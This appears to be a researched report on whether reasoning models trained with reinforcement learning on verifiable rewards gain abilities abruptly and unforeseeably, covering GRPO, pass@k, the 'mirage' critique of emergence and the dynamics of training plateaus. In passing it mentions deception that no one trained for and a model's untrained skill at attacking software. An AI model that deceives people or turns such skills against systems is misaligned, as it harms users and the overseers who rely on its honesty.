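# Do reasoning models gain new abilities unpredictably as reinforcement learning scales up?

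## How reasoning models are trained and what is claimed about them

A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write out its working before answering. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful examples; the rest of the industry soon followed. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely in future. Developers now use far more computation for this training than they did at first, and some say it gives models abilities that appear suddenly and that nobody predicted.

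Whether they are right also matters outside the laboratories. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that a dangerous ability that appears without warning leaves little time to prepare. But the claim has several parts, and people often offer evidence for one part as if it supported the others. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how the training works.

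### From predicting text to reasoning

Developers start with pretraining. They run a very large body of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) points out that this objective has stayed the same while networks have grown from 1.5 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3.

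Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" The network may well contain the fact about Paris, but nothing in its training has made a reply more likely than another question. Much of the dispute over reasoning models concerns this gap between what a model can do occasionally and what it does reliably. Researchers call closing this gap "elicitation."

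A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before stating its answer. Earlier models would produce one if users asked for step-by-step working, and it helped, especially in mathematics. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, noted in early 2025 that models such as the original GPT-4 improved very little when asked to think for longer, and that reinforcement learning made long chains useful.

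The reinforcement learning discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues coined in *Tulu 3* (2024). Before that, developers mostly trained chatbots on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and its score served as the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the outcome. For a problem that asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer contains 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward usually doesn't depend on the reasoning in between, so a model can be rewarded for reaching 77 through bad reasoning.

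Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, which is why mathematics and programming came first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms still generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

Most developers train the base model on some worked examples of reasoning before RLVR begins. Zero RL skips that stage and applies RLVR directly to the base model. The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Zero RL helps researchers trace the source of an ability because, without the worked examples, either the base model already had the ability or reinforcement learning added it.

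### One training step

The most widely discussed procedure for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, whereas its predecessor needed a second large network to estimate how well an answer was likely to do.

Suppose the problem is a piece of school mathematics. The current model writes eight separate answers, each with its own chain of thought. They differ because the model picks each token at random, in line with the probabilities it has computed. The checker then marks them, and two turn out to be right. The average reward in the group is 2/8, or 0.25. For each answer the procedure now computes an "advantage":

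advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the two right answers more probable and those of the six wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The standard version also limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of any answer, and adds a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty to let the model explore more widely.

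Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistake that didn't affect the result, the update makes that mistake more likely too. The difference between good and bad steps shows up in the rewards only over many problems.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
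|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A single success among seven failures gets the largest boost. But when every answer fails or every answer succeeds, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the checker's marks. Many developers therefore filter their problems beforehand, and Lambert describes a common practice of keeping only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

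RLVR rewards answers that the model itself has produced, so it has to start from problems the model sometimes gets right. Training may still go further, because a problem out of reach at the start may come within reach once the model has improved on easier ones. Some developers save harder problems for later in training for this reason. The process is also very repetitive. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in training R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems at every step and ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

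### Counting attempts

To say that a model lacks an ability, one has to say how many chances it had. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a particular problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. With a 0.1% success rate and 1,024 attempts, the chance is about 64%. A model that almost always fails a problem can therefore be more likely than not to solve it at least once, given enough attempts. The result depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. With a 0.1% success rate and only 100 attempts, the chance of a success is about 10%, and a tester who stopped there would probably conclude that the model could not solve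 the problem.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found a reliable way to estimate the figure. Making only k attempts at each problem gives a noisy result, so they made 200, counted the successes, and calculated how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success. For example, if one attempt in the 200 succeeds, half of all selections of 100 contain it, so the estimate for that problem is 50%. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100.

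Those two figures measure different things. One model might solve each problem in a test on 10% of attempts, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% on a single attempt. Given 100 attempts per problem, the first model solves practically everything, while the second still solves only 10%. A model's coverage is the set of problems it can solve within some large, stated number of attempts, so the first model's coverage is about ten times as large as the second's.

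Coverage is of little use to a user who cannot tell which attempt is right. When Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick a working program from 100 attempts, a further trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems. It solved 44.5% when they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Training that makes a model succeed on a problem in most attempts, rather than one in a hundred, is therefore very useful in practice even if coverage stays the same. It still counts as elicitation, because a new ability, in the strict sense, is one that the comparison model lacks even with many attempts.

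### What "scale" can mean

People who say that abilities appear "with scale" may be referring to any of four quantities: the number of parameters, pretraining compute, RL compute, or compute at answering time. Pretraining compute is the total calculation used in pretraining, which rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text. RL compute is the calculation used in reinforcement learning, including generating the sampled answers. Compute at answering time grows when a finished model writes a longer chain of thought or makes several attempts.

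Compute for reinforcement learning (RL) and compute for pretraining can grow separately. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning cost around $1 million, at a time when leading laboratories were often spending tens of millions on pretraining a single model. RL compute therefore started low and could grow many times over in a short period. Current claims are mostly about that growth. The older debate about sudden abilities concerned parameters and pretraining, so its findings do not necessarily apply to RL.

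The effects of these quantities can also be hard to separate within a single run. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports a significant jump in performance and answer length at that point. On a graph of performance against training steps, the jump would look like a sudden effect of more reinforcement learning, although the company attributes it to the new limit. Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret, because a developer's new model may have more parameters, more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and longer answers than the last one, and a higher score does not show which of these was responsible.

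### The argument for expecting surprises

Put as a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. Reinforcement learning gives models abilities that they lacked.
2. These abilities arrive abruptly.
3. Nobody can forecast them from smaller training runs.
4. Some of them are abilities that no one trained for.
5. Laboratories use similar methods.

Therefore, other laboratories should expect similar surprises.

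The premises come from different people, who do not always agree. On the first premise, DeepSeek's researchers started from the hypothesis that reinforcement learning without human examples would encourage "novel reasoning capabilities" (*DeepSeek-R1*). Pachocki, by contrast, describes the early work at OpenAI as "unlocking" pretrained models' capability to form chains of thought, which sounds much more like elicitation.

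Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model reports a "striking leap in scores" on many tests, and Pachocki expects further jumps at least as large over the next few years if development continues on its current path. A leap from one release to the next is real progress, but it doesn't show whether scores rose suddenly or steadily between them, and outsiders rarely see the scores of the versions in between.

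Pachocki also gives some support to the third premise. He writes that OpenAI puts a lot of effort into testable predictions, but that its large training runs are still experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He is in a position to know, but he claims only that this happens sometimes, and he does not say which results were surprising.

Mythos is again the usual example for the fourth. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill at attacking software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Something similar happened before reasoning models existed. Chen and colleagues recall that GPT-3 could write simple programs even though OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to.

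Lambert finds that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same way as R1. This is good evidence about developers who publish their methods, but the developers of the most advanced models have not released full details of theirs.

Popular accounts tend to combine the claims that abilities are new, that they appear suddenly and that they are unpredictable. Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), written before reasoning models arrived, made all three when it said that computer scientists had not expected models to "suddenly handle so many new, unpredictable" tasks. The word "emergent" makes these claims easier to confuse because it has several meanings. As CSET explains, it originally described systems whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts, and in that sense everything a neural network learns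 is emergent. Researchers later used it for abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably with scale, although the best-known definition, from 2022, requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Some researchers also apply "emergent" to unwanted behaviour, such as deception that no one trained for, but that concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

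This report uses four plainer words to distinguish the claims. An ability is *new* if the comparison model lacks it even with many attempts, and *abrupt* if measured performance stays near its floor and then rises over a short range of scale or training. It is *unforeseen* if no one could have forecast it from the evidence available beforehand, and *untargeted* if no training task was chosen to produce it. An ability can have any one of these properties without the other three, as some invented cases show.

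Suppose a laboratory trains a model to break a made-up cipher that the base model failed to break in all 10,000 attempts. Training starts with short messages and moves on to longer ones, and accuracy rises by one or two percentage points every hundred steps, as the researchers expected from a smaller run. The model has gained a new ability, but it did so gradually and predictably, and the laboratory was training for that ability.

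Suppose a base model can convert dates between calendars but puts the result in the required format only once in fifty attempts, and the laboratory trains it with a reward for the format. In five small trial runs, the score rises from 2% to 95% between steps 100 and 150, and it does so again in the full run. The change is abrupt, but the researchers knew it was coming and had trained for it, and the base model could already do the task.

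A third laboratory trains a model on contract law. Its base model already solves each test problem occasionally. Every smaller run levelled off at 20%, and the engineers had no reason to expect a different result from the large run, but it climbs slowly and steadily to 60%. The engineers did not foresee this improvement, even though it was gradual and in an ability they were trying to improve.

In the last case, a model trained only on mathematics gets a little better at chess puzzles, going from 10% to 20% over the whole run. The training did not target chess, but the improvement is neither unpredictable nor a new ability, because earlier models in the same series made the same gradual gain and the base model can solve the puzzles with enough attempts.

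An ability may have several of these properties, but each needs its own evidence. Sampling many attempts from the base model helps show whether the ability is new, and measuring it frequently during training shows whether it appeared abruptly. Calling it unforeseen requires knowing what forecasts were possible beforehand. Calling it untargeted requires knowing what was in the training data, which for the leading models usually means relying on the developer's account.

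The conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. Even if the first is false, and reinforcement learning only makes models reliable at what they could already do occasionally, the change could still catch a model's developer and everyone else unprepared. A model that goes from finding a serious software flaw in 1% of attempts to finding one in 63% would be an example, though it has gained no new ability in the strict sense. The third premise is less secure, because it concerns what smaller runs can reveal to the laboratory training the model. Once that laboratory announces its result, its rivals have evidence that it lacked, so they have some warning that the same jump may occur in their own models.

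## When a sudden rise in scores is a product of measurement

The idea that abilities appear suddenly is older than reasoning models. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers who compared pretrained models of different sizes found tasks on which small models failed almost completely and large ones did well. In 2023, three researchers at Stanford argued that much of the suddenness came from the way people scored the answers. Developers score reasoning models in similar ways, so a sudden rise in those scores could have the same cause.

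### The evidence from model size

GPT-3's arithmetic was the standard example of a sudden rise in scores. OpenAI trained eight versions of the model, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest got 80%. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), also noted the jump between the two largest versions.

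Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, the definition mentioned earlier, and concluded that such abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size and then rises well above it. Many of their cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. Another case was MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

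Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test with 540 billion parameters and neither change. This is better evidence of an unforeseen ability than a sudden rise on a graph, because GPT-3's developers had recorded a different explanation for the failure beforehand.

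GPT-3's largest version is 13 times the size of the next largest, so the graphs can't show whether scores leapt from 8% to 80% at one particular size or climbed steadily across the gap. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, at nearly three times the size, did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

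### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, any mistake spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A model whose step accuracy improves steadily from 80% to 99% goes from almost never finishing the 20-step task to usually finishing it. Most of the gain comes late, because one more percentage point of step accuracy adds about 0.3 points to the task success rate when step accuracy is 80%, but about 8 points when it is 95%.

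A small test exaggerates the effect. With 70% accuracy per step, the model's success rate is about 0.08%, and it would score zero on a test of 100 problems 92% of the time. At 80% per step, it is more than ten times as likely to solve a problem, but it would still score zero on the test nearly a third of the time.

GPT-3's gains in addition look less dramatic when measured per digit. If an answer has three digits and the model is equally likely to get each one right, then scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That is still a large improvement, but it starts from about 22% rather than near zero.

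Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this reasoning into a general model. Pretraining reduces a quantity called the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. They assumed, as many experiments suggest, that the average loss falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

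loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

If loss falls smoothly, the probability of a correct token, roughly exp(−loss), rises smoothly. When an answer of n tokens counts as correct only if every token is right, the expected score is exp(−loss)^n, which for long answers stays near zero before rising sharply. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers gives an expected total of n × (1 − exp(−loss)), which falls gradually.

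Multiple-choice tests create jumps differently. The usual score gives full credit when the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other, and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with scale but the test shows only whether it has passed a threshold. On one question, raising the probability of the right option from 24% to 26% can turn a failure into a success. The score on a whole test jumps this way only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale. Otherwise the average rises gradually.

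### How Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the explanation

The researchers first collected answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. When they scored each answer as entirely right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers rose suddenly with model size. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems, and on this larger test even the smallest model scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as one would predict by multiplying the probabilities of getting each token right.

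Schaeffer and colleagues next examined the published results on BIG-Bench. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of sudden improvement. Exact match with a target answer and the multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so if the abilities themselves were appearing suddenly, more of the other metrics should have shown it. The jumps in the results for Google's LaMDA models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

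Finally, they deliberately produced sudden abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported them before. They trained networks of increasing size on handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly. When they gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly, scores rose sharply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that when people check enough combinations of task, metric and model family, a few will show a jump by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with around 40 metrics and 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper puts it at about a million, apparently a slip).

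The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title suggests. The researchers write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

### What a smoother measure leaves unexplained

The all-or-nothing score is the right one for many purposes. A computer program with one wrong line in twenty may not run, and a network attack that fails at step 19 of 20 doesn't achieve its goal. Predicting when a model will be able to carry out such an attack requires the success rate for the whole task, which rises from 1% to 36% as step accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. Whether an ability appears abruptly therefore depends partly on the measure, and anyone who claims that one does should name the measure.

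The reply is also less convincing about prediction than about abruptness. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks improved with model size even while accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the small models were making progress that the accuracy scores did not show. But they could not use this to predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Even with a smooth curve, a forecaster has to choose the measure in advance, extend its trend to a larger model, and convert the result into success on the whole task. The conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for step accuracy is 95%, give or take two points, the forecast for a 20-step task ranges from 23% to 54%. Real steps are also not independent, and usually no one knows how many a task requires. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the Stanford work had not fully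 dispelled the notion of emergence. Schaeffer returned to the problem with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

Testers can, however, compensate for small tests before the jump by sampling more answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a method that keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two are right, then estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. This can distinguish a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 1,000, even though both would score zero on an ordinary test. It does not work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. A later section discusses how well such measurements support forecasts.

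Some scores still jump when researchers change the metric. Wei and colleagues scored three of their tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the sudden rise remained under all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures.

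### Two hundred runs of the same model

Nearly all of this evidence came from one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. But each run depends partly on chance, because a random seed determines the network's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when only the seed changes.

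Researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to add numbers. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test, so a model had to learn a method that also worked on longer numbers. The researchers varied the models' size by adding layers and by making each layer wider. For each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds.

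In the smallest networks, every run failed the longer additions. At intermediate sizes, runs tended to get either most of the additions right or almost none. The share of runs that succeeded rose mostly gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result switched from failure to success at one particular size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a similar switch.

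Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises by 20 points with each increase in size:

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

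The average score rises in a straight line, but a laboratory that trains only one model at each size doesn't see that average. It has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, and another laboratory using the same method may see the jump at a different size. In most of the remaining cases, the score rises, falls and rises again.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups. They replaced accuracy with the model's worst loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. So these jumps are real in a sense that Schaeffer's explanation does not cover, because a given model either has learned the general method or has not. The odds of success changed abruptly only at the smallest sizes, where no run with fewer than three layers did well but some with three did. The researchers interpret three layers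 as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a graph with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

Small networks that add numbers are very different from GPT-3, but training hundreds of large language models for an experiment would be too expensive. The researchers instead took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and continued training it on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and repeated the training 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero, well below the 25% that guessing would give, because the models did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, and with more than 20%, they all scored around chance or better. For a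 Qwen2.5 model three times as large, 10% was enough for all runs to reach that level. Much of the difference between runs was whether the model had learned to answer a multiple-choice question with one of the choices, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder skills.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines sudden gains in ordinary pretraining. It uses Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and covers ten seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test was whether a model could continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in its input. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to do this, but at different points in training. At smaller sizes, some never did. The probability that a model gave the correct token, a continuous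 measure, stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined attention, which a transformer uses to determine which earlier tokens affect its next prediction. The relevant attention patterns formed at the same time as the ability. When the researchers copied those patterns for 16 of the network's components into the last saved version that failed, it recovered most of the missing performance. Scoring cannot explain these jumps, though the skills are very simple and the models are tiny by current standards.

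Whether or not a model learns a task in one small run, another run at the same size may turn out differently. A forecaster who did many small runs might still see the odds of success improving before a typical run succeeded.

### Pretraining loss instead of size

Some of the disorder in the older graphs comes from plotting performance against model size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can be better than a large one trained on little. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted performance against pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets.

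Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and school mathematics problems in both languages), all the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. This would also explain the older findings, because if loss falls smoothly with size for a given amount of training text, only models above a certain size will reach the threshold.

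Du and colleagues describe a gradual climb past the threshold. Such an ability is hard to foresee, because one cannot tell from the flat stretch where it will end, but its rise is not abrupt in this report's sense.

They also found a problem with the Brier score, the measure that had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, even though it knows no more than the first. In Du's experiments the Brier score improved before the threshold, but it did not get below 0.75 until the loss fell to about 2.2. A smooth curve may therefore show only that a model is becoming less confident in its guesses. This may not have happened with LaMDA, but the smooth curve alone is not enough to show that its abilities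 grew gradually.

Later work supports the link between loss and ability, within limits. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models that differed in size and in how their training data was stretched all fell on one curve. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that transformers of every size except the smallest learned artificial recall tasks at nearly the same loss. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the relationship holds as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Different text gives different losses, so a loss of 2.2 from one laboratory can't be applied to another's model.

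Two models trained on the same data can evidently have almost the same loss and still differ in whether they have a particular ability, at least close to the threshold. In the experiments by Zhao's group, the training loss varied smoothly from seed to seed, while the MMLU results split into two groups. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, and finds that some with similar pretraining loss perform differently on later tasks.

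### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Probabilities multiply in almost the same way in reasoning models, since a long chain of thought has many places to go wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* They used GRPO to train models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then gave them problems that required two to five operations in a row. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

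In a worked example from Wang and colleagues, training raises accuracy on each of five steps from 30% to 70%, which raises success on the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%. They call this a new capability because they count a problem as out of reach if a model fails all 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. By this report's stricter standard, training in this example elicits an ability the model already had.

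Luck also plays a part in reinforcement learning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. The models had nine such rules to learn. Of 210 runs in which the pretraining data rarely showed the switch, 138 learned it for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. As the switch became rarer in the pretraining data, the number of successful runs fell from 21 in 30 to 10 in 30 and then to none. This closely resembles the pattern in Zhao's additions, although Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could estimate the odds of success before reinforcement learning from how often the base model succeeded.

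The loss threshold applies less well to reinforcement learning. Du's group tested models straight after pretraining, and they cite earlier studies in which models with equal loss performed differently after further training. Sparse measurements are easier to avoid, because a developer can test a model every few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, whereas GPT-3's developers had only eight sizes to compare. Outsiders who see only the released models still have few measurements to work with.

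The biggest difference from pretraining is that RLVR uses the all-or-nothing score in training. During pretraining a model learns from every token, so strict marking afterwards can hide its progress but can't prevent it. RLVR usually rewards only the final result. In the 20-step task, with groups of eight attempts and 80% accuracy per step, about 91% of groups contain no success, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from them. At 95% accuracy, only about 3% of groups contain no success. A model that slowly gets better at the steps will therefore start to learn much faster at some point, whichever metric is used to evaluate it.

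## Why reinforcement learning can stall and then improve quickly

Under RLVR, how fast a model improves on a problem depends on how often it already solves it. A model that rarely succeeds learns slowly, so its success rate can stay near zero for a long time. As it succeeds more often, it learns faster, and its success rate can then rise abruptly within a single training run, even if the data, training method and test stay the same.

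### A model with one adjustable number

A very small example is enough to show the effect. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked out exactly how learning proceeds for agents that choose between a few actions. The simplest case has one problem and one adjustable number, θ, which determines the probability p of a right answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is very negative, p is close to 0, and when θ is large, p is close to 1. Plain policy gradient, the older method on which GRPO builds, changes θ in whichever direction raises the expected reward, at a speed proportional to the slope. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is simply p, and its slope is p(1 − p). Over training time t, then:

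dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

To get the speed at which p itself changes, one multiplies by the same slope again:

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

One of the two factors of p comes from the curve that links θ to p, which is almost flat when p is small. The other is specific to reinforcement learning, where a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to reinforce. Together, they make p rise more than 60,000 times as fast at a success rate of 50% as at 0.1%.

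The time needed to get from one success rate to another is the change in

2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

Starting from 0.1%, the model takes about 905 arbitrary units of time to reach 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. Whatever the unit, getting to 1% takes 88% of the run, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes less than 3%.

While p is small, the term 1/p dominates, so the plateau lasts roughly 1/p units, where p is the starting success rate. A model that starts at 0.01% therefore stays on the plateau about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.1%. The success rate still rises slowly during the plateau. Halfway through, the model that started at 0.1% has reached 0.2%, but it would probably still score zero on a test of 100 problems.

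Anyone who measures the starting rate accurately can calculate when the abrupt rise in this example will come. Real training runs are harder to forecast, and a later section covers the curves that researchers fit to them.

### What GRPO changes

GRPO gives a rare success a larger boost than plain policy gradient does, which should shorten the plateau. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that when answers are either right or wrong, plain policy gradient maximises p, the probability of a right answer. GRPO with very large groups instead maximises the arcsine of √p, which is much steeper near zero. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) similarly finds that the GRPO update scales with √(p(1 − p)) rather than p(1 − p).

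Real groups are small, however. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain any success. In all the others the advantages are zero, and rescaling zero achieves nothing. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for groups of a given size. Applied to the model with one adjustable number, their results give these times:

| Training method | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 90% |
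|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 905 | 95 | 27 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 236 | 27 | 11 |
| GRPO, extremely large groups | 43 | 14 | 11 |
| Supervised learning | 2.3 | 2.5 | 13 |

With groups of 16, GRPO reaches 1% almost four times as fast as plain policy gradient, but getting there still takes 86% of the run. Bigger groups shorten this stage further but require more attempts per step.

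Schaul and colleagues also found that supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answer, has no plateau. Reinforcement learning can get the same effect by sampling until a right answer turns up and then training on it. Davis and Recht show that this method maximises the logarithm of the success rate, p. But at a success rate of 0.1%, each right answer takes about 1,000 attempts to find, so the method reduces the number of updates while increasing the number of attempts needed for each one.

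### What the small model leaves out

These equations describe average updates, but individual updates are noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that if a group contains only one success, the GRPO update has only one attempt to reinforce. A real run could therefore leave the plateau well before or after the calculated time. Common optimisers such as Adam also enlarge small updates, which should shorten the plateau.

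Real problems can usually be solved in several ways, but the small model allows only one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with three correct answers, in which GRPO settled on one even when all three started equally likely. The other two became so rare that the model stopped sampling them, and they could not recover. A model's success rate can therefore rise quickly while it loses some of its ways of solving the problem.

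The most important omission is the effect of training on other problems. A language model uses the same parameters for everything, so training on one problem can raise or lower its success rate on another that it has never solved. Without the increases, the model would have almost no chance of learning to solve many problems.

### When there are no successes at all

The plateau never ends if the model never succeeds, and Davis and Recht point out that no version of policy gradient can get around this. Such failure is common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a popular set of mathematics training problems. The model found a right answer to fewer than half of the problems.

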